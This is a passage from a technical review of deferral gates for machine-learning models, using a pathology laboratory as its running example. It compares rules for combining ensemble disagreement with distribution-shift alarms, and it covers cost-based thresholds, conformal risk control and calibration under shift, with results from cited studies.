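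*Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) tests an "either" rule on 21 tabular datasets with ten kinds of artificial shift. The rule combines two window tests, one on the input features and one on the model's predictions, so the experiment concerns shift alarms and not disagreement on single inputs. The table gives the share of shifts detected with 1,000 records for four of the ten kinds.

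| Shift | Test on predictions | Test on features | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Slight random noise | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Noise designed to change the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Only records close to the smallest class kept | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The combination matched or beat both of its parts for each of these shifts. With 2,000 records, its overall accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the features alone and 0.63 for the predictions alone. With ten records, its accuracy was only 0.22. A detector that never raises an alarm would score 0.09, since there were ten shifted cases for every unshifted one.

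Part of the advantage comes from better tuning. The Bonferroni correction, which would run each of the two tests at 2.5 per cent, is too strict if the tests largely repeat each other. With two classes, for example, testing the predicted probability of one class is the same as testing the other. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt therefore compared random splits of unshifted data 100 times and set the alarm level so that 5 per cent of these comparisons gave false alarms. The published scores above are for a tuned combination and untuned single tests, but tuning improved the single tests as well.

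Both rules discard information by reducing each signal to a yes or no. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) keeps more of it by converting every score into a p-value, the share of normal cases with a score at least as extreme. This puts signals on a common scale even when their distributions have very different shapes, which subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation does not do. The paper then merges the p-values with methods from meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies.

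Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values. For two independent p-values with product t, the combined p-value is t(1 − ln t). If the disagreement on a slide and the window test both have a p-value of 0.08, neither is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the combined value of 0.039 is. But if the signals always moved together, the second would add no information and the correct value would still be 0.08. Dadalto and colleagues note that p-values from several tests on the same sample are often correlated, and they add a correction for this.

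### Letting the alarm lower the threshold

A third rule makes the gate more cautious during a shift alarm without stopping all clearances. The gate defers a slide if d > τ₀ when there is no alarm, and if d exceeds a lower threshold, τ₁, during an alarm.

There is some theory behind this rule. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best possible decision when some inputs come from the familiar distribution and others from an unfamiliar one. Let m be the probability of the most likely class, assuming the input is familiar, and let r be the input's probability density under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its density under the familiar one. Let c_in be the price of rejecting a familiar input and c_out the price of accepting an unfamiliar one. The total loss is lowest if the system rejects an input whenever

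1 − m > (c_in − c_out·r) / (1 − c_in − c_out).

The left side is the risk of error on a familiar input, and the right side is the highest risk the system should tolerate. With c_in = 0.05 and c_out = 0.10, that limit is 5.9 per cent when r is 0 and 2.9 per cent when r is 0.25. At r = 0.5 it reaches zero, and the system should reject the input however confident the model is.

*SCOD* (2024) reaches a similar result. On a plot of risk of error against density ratio, a straight line separates the inputs to accept from those to reject, though inputs exactly on the line may be accepted or rejected at random. The "either" rule has a rectangular boundary instead, so it accepts an input just below both thresholds, even though the two moderate warnings together may justify rejecting it.

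The formula needs a density ratio for each input, which the window test doesn't provide. But c_in and c_out depend partly on the share of incoming inputs that are familiar, and an alarm is evidence that this share has dropped. Lowering the threshold for the whole window crudely accounts for that drop.

To compare the rules, suppose that the lowered threshold defers 30 per cent of normal slides. Suppose also that, after a harmful shift, the normal threshold defers 15 per cent of slides and catches 60 per cent of errors, as before, while the lowered threshold defers 40 per cent of slides and catches 85 per cent of errors. Finally, assume that the alarm is on for 80 per cent of slides and 80 per cent of errors after the shift, independently of ensemble disagreement.

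| Rule | Normal cases deferred | Errors missed after the shift | Cases deferred after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| Shift alarm only | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| Either | 5.95% | 8% | 83% |
| Both | 0.05% | 52% | 12% |
| Alarm lowers the threshold | 5.25% | 20% | 35% |

With these numbers, lowering the threshold misses as many errors as relying on the alarm alone, but defers fewer than half as many cases after the shift. The "either" rule misses the fewest errors, but the model decides few cases until the alarm ends. If a missed tumour is far worse than an extra reading, the laboratory should choose "either", provided it has enough pathologists.

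The lowered threshold still misses errors on which the ensemble members closely agree. The laboratory could therefore lower the threshold when only the MMD test raises an alarm, because that test also responds to harmless changes, and defer every case when a test for harmful changes raises an alarm too.

### Learning the gate from past errors

Instead of choosing a rule by hand, engineers can train one on cases where they know whether the model was right:

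1. Collect labelled cases that the ensemble did not train on.
2. Record the signals for each case and whether the model's answer was wrong.
3. Train a small second model to predict the probability of an error from the signals.
4. Defer a new case if this probability exceeds a threshold.

*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) follows this procedure for medical images. Its second model, the dynamic gating network, is a small neural network whose inputs are the highest class probability in the ensemble's averaged prediction and the entropy of that prediction. The paper reports that, on twelve sets of X-ray, CT and MRI images, the executed error, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 68.2 per cent lower than with a standard ensemble and a plain confidence threshold.

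They also compared the learned gate with a fixed formula that adds the second signal to the first. The table shows the average executed error on two sets of CT images.

| Gate | Brain haemorrhage | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.0334 | 0.0058 |
| Fixed formula | 0.0282 | 0.0081 |
| Learned gate | 0.0089 | 0.0020 |

Adding a signal by a fixed formula helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, whereas the learned gate helped on both. The size of the gain is hard to trust, though, because all the deferral rates published for the haemorrhage images are multiples of one in 30, which suggests a test set of about 30 images. If so, the learned gate deferred two images and the standard ensemble deferred five, and each let two errors through. On another haemorrhage dataset, a plain ensemble of three networks had less than half the average executed error of a plain ensemble of five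 (0.0087 versus 0.0221), so chance may play a large part in these results.

Nguyen Hong and colleagues call the entropy of the averaged prediction "disagreement", but it measures total uncertainty, which was the same for slides A and B although only B's members disagreed. With only two classes, this entropy is a function of the highest class probability, so it adds no information to a gate that already uses that probability. A gate that treats less confident answers as riskier would then rank cases exactly as confidence alone does. Detecting a haemorrhage is normally a two-class task, so it is unclear where the large gain came from. In the laboratory, the natural inputs for such a gate would be the averaged tumour probability and the mutual information.

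In *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) combine nine uncertainty measures, some in several versions. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, learns from these measures when to withhold the classifier's output. They trained it on the results of eight classifiers on 29 datasets, mostly from network security and hardware monitoring, and tested it on four others.

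In the best case, a network traffic classifier was wrong on 22.6 per cent of its inputs. The forest withheld 22.6 per cent of the outputs, and no errors remained. In another case, a decision tree was wrong 14.8 per cent of the time, and only 60 per cent of the withheld outputs were errors. Based on the published figures, about 87 per cent of the tree's outputs were executed, and about 8 per cent of those were wrong.

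By a standard importance score, measures that compare separately trained models, including agreement with a second classifier and agreement among classifiers trained on parts of the data, accounted for 87 per cent of the forest's decisions. A novelty measure that does not use the classifier's output accounted for less than 2 per cent. These results support using disagreement, but importance scores are unreliable when the measures overlap, and a novelty measure can contribute little if the data contain few novel inputs.

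To learn how to respond to a shift alarm, any gate needs labelled errors from many different shifts, but the laboratory may have had only two or three. Every slide in a window has the same alarm status, so even thousands of labelled slides from those shifts amount to only a few examples. Dadalto and colleagues cite the lack of representative unfamiliar data as a reason to avoid learned combinations altogether. Nguyen Hong and colleagues, whose gate has no shift test, acknowledge that a distribution shift can harm its results. A reasonable compromise is to learn the part of the gate that handles single slides and set its response to an alarm by hand.

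### Sending each signal to its own response

The rules so far all lead to deferral, but different problems may need different responses. If a scanner's lamp is failing, a technician can replace it, which is better than having pathologists read hundreds of badly lit slides.

In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a simulated robot arm that has to lift a cube. One signal measures how far the current sensor readings are from normal. When it exceeds its threshold, the system replaces the readings with an average of five fresh ones. The other signal comes from five networks that predict the next readings from the current ones and the arm's action. If their average prediction is too far from the actual readings, the system reduces the arm's commands by 30 per cent.

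These signals differ from those in the laboratory's gate. The first assesses single readings instead of a window. The second measures the ensemble's error instead of its disagreement, since a robot can observe the error a moment later. The experiment still tests the combination rule directly, because Kumar and colleagues also tried a version in which either signal triggers both responses. The table gives the percentage of successful lifts in 1,000 attempts.

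| Controller | No disturbance | Sensor noise | Cube twice as heavy | Noise and heavy cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Either signal triggers both responses | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Each signal triggers its own response | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

With the heavy cube, the "either" version did slightly worse than the unmodified controller. It replaced accurate sensor readings on 17.2 per cent of time steps, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of gentler commands. It also did worse than the unmodified controller with three other changes to the cube's mass or friction. Giving each signal its own response avoids this problem because each disturbance rarely triggers the wrong signal. Sensor noise triggered the sensor signal on 85.2 per cent of time steps and the prediction signal on 1.8 per cent. The heavy cube triggered the sensor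 signal on 6.1 per cent and the prediction signal on 12.4 per cent.

The main limitation is that the new sensor readings come from the simulator, which knows the arm's true state and adds fresh noise to it. A real robot would have to filter its noisy readings and would probably gain less. The result also depends on unnecessary responses being harmful. A pathologist's reading takes time but does not make the diagnosis worse, so an "either" rule is less risky in the laboratory than on the robot.

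The laboratory could read any slide on which the ensemble's disagreement is high. After a shift alarm, it could check the scanner and read a random sample of cleared slides, keeping the lowered threshold in force until both are complete. A more elaborate gate could continually estimate which kind of drift is under way and choose the response accordingly.

### Signals that depend on each other

The calculations above assume that the signals are independent among wrong clearances and, separately, among right ones. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on each other.

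The two signals are unlikely to be independent if they use the same features. Suppose a laboratory runs the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on features from one of the ensemble's networks. If a new scanner changes those features, the networks are likely to disagree more and the MMD is likely to rise. If the networks have all learned to ignore the detail that identifies a new kind of tumour, neither signal responds. With shared features, the shift test therefore tends to catch the errors that disagreement would have caught anyway.

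*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of blood and faecal tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas that allow for dependence. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of errors that the signals catch, and let c be their covariance among errors, which is the share that both catch minus s₁s₂. The rules then miss the following shares of errors:

- "Either" misses (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + c.
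- "Both" misses 1 − (s₁s₂ + c).

*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the maximum covariance as min(s₁, s₂) − s₁s₂ and uses half of this maximum to represent moderate dependence. With s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = 0.8, the maximum is 0.12.

| Dependence among errors | "Either" misses | "Both" misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 52% |
| Moderate | 14% | 46% |
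| Maximum | 20% | 40% |

When positive dependence among errors is at its maximum, the "either" rule misses as many errors as the shift alarm alone, so disagreement adds nothing to error detection. Positive dependence among correct clearances makes the false alarms overlap, so at its maximum the rule defers 5 per cent of normal cases instead of 5.95. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that the "either" rule catches the most errors when the signals are negatively correlated among errors, because each then tends to catch what the other misses.

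The laboratory can measure the dependence by counting. Suppose it has 100 wrong clearances from shifted data. Both signals caught 54 of them, only disagreement caught 6, only the shift alarm caught 26, and 14 escaped both. The phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables, is

φ = (54 × 14 − 6 × 26) / √(60 × 40 × 80 × 20) = 0.31.

The correlation between the two signals is zero if they are independent. The laboratory should compute it separately for wrong and correct clearances. If the two groups were pooled, the signals would appear correlated because both respond more often to errors. The estimate also requires many windows, since the shift test gives only one alarm result per window, so 100 errors from two windows provide only two results.

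If there are too few real shifts, the laboratory can create artificial ones by recolouring labelled slides. It can also measure the dependence between the two signals under normal conditions without labels. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a method for detecting inputs altered to mislead a classifier, repeatedly draws two separate samples from clean data and computes two window statistics for each pair. It then estimates how the statistics vary together and gives less weight to evidence that both provide.

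In a simplified version, let a and b be the two statistics in units of their standard deviations, with correlation ρ. The combined statistic is (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²). If a and b are both 2, it equals 8 when the signals are independent but only 4.2 when their correlation is 0.9, because the second signal then adds little information to the first.

Designing the signals to be different is better still. The laboratory could base the shift test on features from a separate network or on simple colour measurements. Kumar and colleagues trained their prediction networks on noisy readings paired with noise-free targets, so that sensor noise would hardly affect the prediction signal. They also report a correlation of only 0.048 between two such signals, but they measured it while tracking pedestrians in videos, not on the robot arm.

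### Before the window fills

The assumption that the alarm covers 80 per cent of errors does not hold on a new scanner's first day, before the evening test has run. The "either" rule then relies on disagreement alone and misses 40 per cent of errors instead of 8, while the "both" rule misses all of them.

On average, e(1 − s)/q errors get through before the first alarm, where e is the number of wrong clearances proposed per window, s is the share that disagreement catches, and q is the probability that the test detects the shift in any one window. If the new scanner leads to ten wrong clearances a day and s is 0.6, four get through each day. The expected total is then five if q = 0.8 and about 13 if q = 0.3. The formula assumes that detection is independent from day to day, so it underestimates the total if a shift that escapes the test one day is likely to escape it again the next.

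One remedy is to hold each day's clearances until the evening test. If there is an alarm, pathologists can read the slides before any results go out. This delays ordinary reports by a few hours but removes the gap on the first day whenever the test detects the shift. The remedy doesn't work for a robot, which can't postpone its actions in this way.

Some robot monitors assign urgent failures to a fast signal. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduces Sentinel, which runs two detectors in parallel. The fast one looks for erratic behaviour, such as sudden changes of plan that could knock objects over. The slow one looks for a robot that behaves consistently but makes no progress, for instance because it confidently puts an object in the wrong place. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the fast detector checks the consistency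 of the policy's actions over time and can use the MMD as its distance, while the slow one is a model that interprets images and text. An "either" rule, which raises an alarm when either detector does, suits this design because the slow detector covers the failures that the fast one is not meant to catch.

### Errors that raise neither alarm

No combination rule helps if both signals are quiet and the model is wrong. This can happen in several ways.

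When a new class closely resembles known ones, both signals can miss it, and detection can be close to chance. Suppose a new kind of tumour resembles inflamed tissue. The ensemble members agree on "clean", and the window looks normal because inflamed tissue is common in the training data. Reading a random sample of the cleared slides can still find the tumour, because the sample does not depend on either signal. If 1 per cent of the cleared slides contain the tumour, reading 20 a week at random will find one about every five weeks.

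A single odd input may arrive in an otherwise normal window. Dadalto and colleagues describe shifted data as a mixture in which a share β of the inputs comes from a new distribution. The squared MMD between the mixture and the old distribution is β² times the squared MMD between the new and old distributions. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD never exceeds 2, so one odd slide in a window of 220 (β = 1/220) contributes at most 2/220², or about 0.00004, which is too small to distinguish from the random variation between ordinary windows. Only ensemble disagreement can catch such a slide, so it goes undetected if the members agree.

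A shift test can miss slow drift if its reference sample drifts too. Suppose the laboratory's stain fades by 0.02 standard deviations of its normal variation per week, and each week's 1,100 slides serve as the reference for the next. A simple comparison of average colour would then raise an alarm in only 7 or 8 per cent of weeks, barely more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. After a year, the stain would have faded by a full standard deviation. Against a fixed reference sample, the same comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of raising an alarm after about six weeks. The disagreement threshold has a similar problem. If the laboratory keeps resetting it to defer the top 5 per cent of recent slides, the threshold rises as the members become less certain. The laboratory should therefore keep the reference and the threshold fixed, and update them only after labelled slides confirm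 that the model still works.

Finally, an adversary may choose the inputs, altering an image slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer while also trying to keep the gate's signals low. Zhou and colleagues argue that the MMD is poorly suited to detecting such images because it responds mainly to shifts in the average of the features. Altered images tend to differ in the spread of their features, and adding random noise to them also changes their features differently. USAD measures both properties and combines them with the weighting described above. The table shows how often several tests detected one common attack on small photos, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

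| Test | 10 images, all altered | 50 images, all altered | 50 images, a fifth altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on the classifier's features | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| MMD with several kernels (MMD-DUAL) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Spread of the features only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| USAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

When only a fifth of the images were altered, the MMD tests did hardly better than chance, as the factor β² would suggest. The spread alone did better than the combination, because the reaction to noise was nearly useless and diluted the stronger signal. The combination did better when the attacker knew about the test and tried to evade it, apparently because two different statistics are harder to suppress than one. With ten images, the detection rate of the spread test fell from 1.00 to 0.19, while USAD still detected 82 per cent of the attacks. With 20 images, USAD detected nearly all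 of them.

USAD does not distinguish an attack from an innocent change, so a new scanner could also raise an alarm. Like every window test, it offers little protection against someone who alters a single slide. The laboratory has to guard against that with controls outside the gate, such as restricting who can submit images and checking that files have not changed since the scanner produced them.

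## Setting the threshold and bounding the error

The gate's fourth step is to compare the combined score with a threshold. The laboratory has to choose that threshold and then needs evidence that few of the clearances the gate lets through are wrong.

### The cost rule

Let C_def be the cost of a deferral and C_err the cost of a wrong action. If the model is wrong with probability p, acting costs p·C_err on average and deferring costs C_def. The gate should therefore act only if

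p < C_def / C_err.

If a missed tumour is as bad as 200 extra readings, the gate should clear a slide only when the probability of a tumour is below 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. Chow's 1970 rule has the same form and in this case requires the most likely class to have a probability of at least 99.5 per cent.

The rule assumes that the fallback policy is always right. If the pathologist would also miss the tumour with probability q, deferring prevents less harm, and the limit on p rises to C_def/C_err + q. With q at 0.1 per cent, the limit would be 0.6 per cent.

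A gate usually has a score and not an exact probability, so engineers choose the threshold τ by its average cost on labelled cases. Gaus and colleagues write the expected cost per case as

J(τ) = C_err · Risk(τ) · Cov(τ) + C_def · (1 − Cov(τ)),

where Cov is the coverage and Risk the executed error. In an ordinary week, the laboratory's gate defers 200 of 1,000 proposed clearances and misses two tumours. If a missed tumour costs as much as C readings, the week costs 2C + 200. Clearing everything costs 10C, and reading everything costs 1,000. The gate is the cheapest of the three if C is between 25 and 400. If C is higher, the laboratory needs a stricter threshold or should have pathologists read every slide.

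The cost rule applies to the slides near the threshold, not to the average slide. Suppose a looser threshold lets through 100 more slides, one of which contains a tumour. The laboratory should not make this change, because it saves 100 readings but adds an error equivalent to 200 readings. This is true even though the executed error rises to only 3 in 900, or 0.33 per cent, which is below the 0.5 per cent limit for C = 200.

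Engineers can also set the tradeoff between predicting and abstaining during training. In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026) gave a classifier an extra output for abstaining. Training maximizes log(*kp* + *q*), where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct class and *q* is the probability assigned to abstaining. They prove that the best policy always abstains if *k* is below 1 and never abstains if *k* exceeds the number of classes, so useful values lie in between.

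Butt and colleagues used it to sort 266,170 reports of problems with medical devices into four levels of severity. Abstaining on about a tenth of the test reports cut the error rate from 5.32 to 2.77 per cent. By the cost formula, this beats answering every report if an error is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a deferral, and beats deferring every report if an error is less than 36 times as bad. The experiment does not test the method under distribution shift, because the reports were divided into training and test sets at random. Butt and colleagues also warn that near-duplicate reports may be in both sets.

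### Thresholds and scores in robot experiments

Gaus and colleagues asked whether the choice of score or threshold matters more. They used classifiers that recognise what a person is doing, on three datasets. EGO4D consists of first-person video of seven activities, and the classifier was right on about 63.5 per cent of clips. iAssist has eight activities recorded by motion and gaze sensors, and accuracy was 96.5 per cent. GTEA has 20 activities recorded with gaze data, and accuracy was 46 per cent.

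They compared seven uncertainty scores. Four use the probabilities from a single run of one network: their entropy, the margin between the two highest, one minus the highest (least confidence), and a similar score called the variation ratio. Two come from 30 runs of dropout sampling, and one is the entropy of the averaged prediction of three networks. For EGO4D, the table shows each score's rank correlation with errors and how often it led to the same decision as the single network's entropy at the same coverage.

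| Score | Rank correlation with error | Same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.288 | – |
| Margin | 0.288 | 97.9% |
| Variation ratio | 0.287 | 97.8% |
| Least confidence | 0.287 | 97.9% |
| Entropy, dropout sampling | 0.264 | 98.1% |
| Variance, dropout sampling | 0.283 | 99.2% |
| Entropy, three networks | 0.300 | 99.5% |

Switching from entropy to margin changed the accuracy of the executed cases by less than half a percentage point. The threshold matters much more, since the error rate falls from 36.5 to 19.9 per cent if the gate acts only on the tenth of clips with the highest confidence. Whether that is worth the deferrals depends on how much worse an error is than a deferral. The next table gives the expected loss per clip, counting each deferral as one unit.

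| Policy | Error costs 2 deferrals | 4 deferrals | 10 deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0.73 | 1.46 | 3.65 |
| Act on the most confident 10% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Always defer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For example, if an error is as bad as ten deferrals, acting on the most confident 10 per cent of clips gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.199 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.10 per clip, compared with 1 for deferring every clip. Of the three policies, acting on the most confident tenth has the lowest expected loss only if an error is as bad as about 2.6 to 5 deferrals. Above 5, deferring every clip, which needs no model, is better. This is because the gate almost halves the error rate, but the remaining 19.9 per cent still exceeds C_def/C_err.

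Four of the scores use the same list of probabilities, which makes the agreement between the scores less surprising. Only the variance from dropout sampling measures disagreement. Gaus and colleagues did not test an ensemble's mutual information, so their result does not show that using it would lead to the same decisions.

They also found that a weak model cannot produce a useful score. They trained the same architecture on between 5 and 70 per cent of the training data, three times each, and looked for the accuracy at which the score began to rank errors reliably, meaning a rank correlation clearly above zero in all three runs, with a standard deviation between runs below 0.05. The accuracy required was about 33 per cent for GTEA, 58 per cent for EGO4D and 70 per cent for iAssist, so each new task needs its own check.

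In a simulation, a robot had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage. The researchers assigned each of the seven EGO4D activities to one of these manoeuvres, and a wrong manoeuvre could cause a collision. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 7.2 to 35.2 per cent and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When the robot acted equally often under four of the scores, in about 40 per cent of cases, the collision rates were nearly the same. The assignment of activities to manoeuvres is arbitrary, so the simulation illustrates the cost formula but provides little evidence about real robots.

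### Corrupted inputs and new classes

Gaus and colleagues tested thresholds set on clean data under two kinds of shift. First, they corrupted the inputs by dropping frames, adding noise or shuffling frames. With half the frames missing, the accuracy on EGO4D was 60.8 per cent and the rank correlation stayed at 0.30. A threshold that had given 80 per cent coverage on clean clips reduced the error from 38.8 to 11.5 per cent. They do not report the coverage on the corrupted clips, so the gate could have reached this figure by deferring nearly all of them.

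With the gate, the reported error on iAssist fell from 3.47 to 0.10 per cent. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the model's accuracy on the corrupted data was 93.5 per cent, which implies a starting error of 6.5 per cent, not 3.47. On GTEA, the error was 56 per cent with or without the gate.

For the second kind of shift, they left a random fifth of the activities out of training and checked whether entropy was higher on those. The AUROC was 0.35 on EGO4D, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.49 on iAssist, no better than guessing. On EGO4D, the model gave its preferred class an average probability of 0.738 for unknown activities and 0.663 for known ones, so a stricter threshold would raise the share of unknown activities among the executed cases. Detection was better (AUROC 0.67) when the omitted activities were the rarest. The laboratory therefore can't assume that a threshold that works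 on known tissue will work on a new kind of tumour.

### When a stricter threshold helps

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising a gate's confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases it lets through if and only if, at every step, the model is no more accurate on the newly deferred cases than on those that remain. This follows because the accuracy before each step is a weighted average of the accuracies on these two groups. The condition is met if the probability of being right never falls as confidence rises.

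Doku concedes that the theorem essentially requires confidence to measure what it should. In practice, the theorem is useful as a check: the laboratory can sort labelled clearances into bands by disagreement and see whether the error rate rises with disagreement.

In Doku's medical example, a model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to types of care. Accuracy rose steadily across five bands of confidence, from 23.1 to 93.9 per cent, so the condition held. But the gate could handle only 3 per cent of the stays at 93 per cent accuracy, and fewer than 1 per cent at 98.6 per cent accuracy.

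The condition failed when film preferences changed over time. Doku trained a model on early MovieLens ratings and tested it on later ones. One gate rated a prediction as more reliable if the user and the film both had many earlier ratings. Another deferred the predictions on which a five-member ensemble disagreed most. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the remaining predictions, in rating points.

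| Share deferred | Number of earlier ratings | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Counting earlier ratings worked for new users, for whom the model lacked data. It failed when tastes changed, because a long history of old ratings produced high confidence in preferences that no longer held. Ensemble disagreement did much better, although its curve also had one small step in the wrong direction.

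Doku also tried to repair the count-based gate by resetting its threshold on the latest 5,000 ratings. The average error with 15 per cent of cases deferred was slightly higher than with the old threshold (1.032 compared with 1.028). A threshold determines how many cases the gate defers but doesn't change how the score ranks them. If a shift makes that ranking unreliable, the laboratory needs a different score. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for this failure comes mainly from one collection of film ratings.

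### Calibrating the threshold on held-out data

Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 labelled clearances that it kept out of training, 100 of them wrong. If it computes the executed error at many thresholds and chooses the loosest one that meets the target, its error estimate for that threshold is too optimistic, because the selection is biased towards thresholds that happen to do well on this sample.

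Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, corrects for the search:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. Start with the strictest candidate, and test whether the data rule out an executed error above the limit α, with a probability of at most δ of passing a threshold that exceeds it.
3. Move to the next looser candidate after each success, and stop at the first failure.
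4. Use the last candidate that passed.

The procedure needs no Bonferroni correction. It can choose a threshold whose true error exceeds the limit only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, and a single test does that with a probability of at most δ. With δ at 5 per cent, the chosen threshold meets the limit with at least 95 per cent probability.

Conformal methods calibrate a model's output with labelled data and make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. One such method, conformal risk control, limits an average loss. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that the loss must be bounded and move in only one direction as the threshold rises. The data must also be exchangeable, meaning that the labelled cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order.

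In the laboratory, the loss for a proposed clearance could be 1 if it is wrong and the gate lets it through, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled clearances, the method chooses the loosest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of wrong clearances the gate lets through. The 1 added to k allows for the next slide also being a wrong clearance that gets through. To keep these errors to 0.2 per cent of all proposals with n = 10,000, the laboratory can accept at most 19 in the sample.

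Unlike the guarantee from Learn then Test, this one holds on average over possible calibration samples, so the error rate at a particular threshold may exceed the limit. It also limits missed errors as a share of all proposals rather than limiting the executed error. At 80 per cent coverage, missed errors on 0.2 per cent of all proposals give an executed error of 0.25 per cent.

The executed error is harder to control because it does not always fall as the threshold gets stricter. A slightly stricter threshold may remove only correct clearances, so the wrong ones make up a larger share of those left. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by first selecting the cases to accept and then controlling the risk among them. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a guarantee covering both the risk among accepted cases and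 the share accepted, but does not claim robustness to distribution shift.

### Calibrated thresholds after a shift

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but the laboratory needs the gate most when they do not. For example, when the cancer clinic sends its slides, the odds of a tumour are 3.75 times as high, so a slide that would have a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a tumour in an ordinary week has about a 0.75 per cent chance. The score and the ranking do not change, so the old threshold now corresponds to a higher risk.

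Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested how a calibrated threshold performs under new conditions. Four networks draw boxes around cars in laser-scanner data, and a gate rejects uncertain boxes before they reach the vehicle's planner. One uncertainty score is one minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes, so it measures disagreement about position and size. The other is one minus the networks' average confidence that a car is there. Patel and Jung used Learn then Test to limit the share of accepted boxes that are wrong, averaged over frames.

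They then applied the same thresholds, unchanged, to more distant cars, to rain, and to another dataset with its own ensemble. In at least some of their random splits of the data, each change in the table pushed the share of wrong boxes above a limit that the threshold had been suitable for. The AUROC here measures how well wrong boxes can be told apart from correct ones.

| Change | AUROC | Wrong boxes before rejection |
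|---|---|---|
| Near to far cars, KITTI dataset | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far cars, nuScenes dataset | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the score separated wrong boxes from correct ones as well as before, but there were more wrong boxes, and they were spread differently over the frames. As a result, the share of wrong boxes among the accepted ones rose from 9 to 17 per cent in one split of the data, although Patel and Jung had chosen the threshold to limit it to 10 per cent. Disagreement scores were generally lower on KITTI than on nuScenes, so a threshold carried over from nuScenes accepted about 25 per cent of the wrong boxes on KITTI instead of 8. A laboratory that monitored only the AUROC would have missed both problems.

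Some thresholds met a stricter limit of 1 per cent after the move, but they accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct boxes. A gate can meet any limit on wrong actions by rejecting almost everything, so every such claim should include the coverage.

Counting individual frames also overstates the evidence, because successive frames are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings, they had 150 from nuScenes and 45 from KITTI, too few to show that any threshold met the 1 per cent limit. The data also did not show that any moved threshold exceeded its limit.

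If the shift affects only the inputs, engineers can correct the calibration by weighting each labelled case by w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), the ratio of its probability densities under the new and old conditions. Suppose skin samples rise from 10 to 50 per cent of the laboratory's slides. Each labelled skin slide then gets a weight of 5, and every other labelled slide 0.56. The estimate depends heavily on the relatively few skin slides, so 1,000 labelled slides provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

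*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large ratios may require larger calibration samples, and that capping the weights makes them less variable but generally adds bias. In practice the laboratory must estimate the weights, and the paper's guarantee does not cover thresholds chosen that way. If a new scanner produces colours that never occur in the old slides, p_old(x) is zero and no finite weight exists. Weighting therefore helps when the mix of familiar slides changes, but not when the slides are unfamiliar.

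Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, also require a minimum coverage. Their procedure either certifies that the executed error is low enough and the coverage high enough, or refuses to certify anything. They prove that if the weights are unknown, no procedure can reach the best possible performance for all covariate shifts with bounded weights, however large the sample.

They tested several methods in 1,024 simulated settings. Their procedure issued certificates in 583 settings with exact weights, but in only eight with estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong. A method that treated its estimates as correct had significant violations in 662 settings, and weighted conformal prediction without a joint guarantee had them in 40. On a real shift, from one collection of questions and answers to another based on news articles, their procedure issued no certificate.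 That is a sensible result for a high-stakes gate, since the laboratory can send more slides to pathologists until it has new labels.

### A risk bound from random labels

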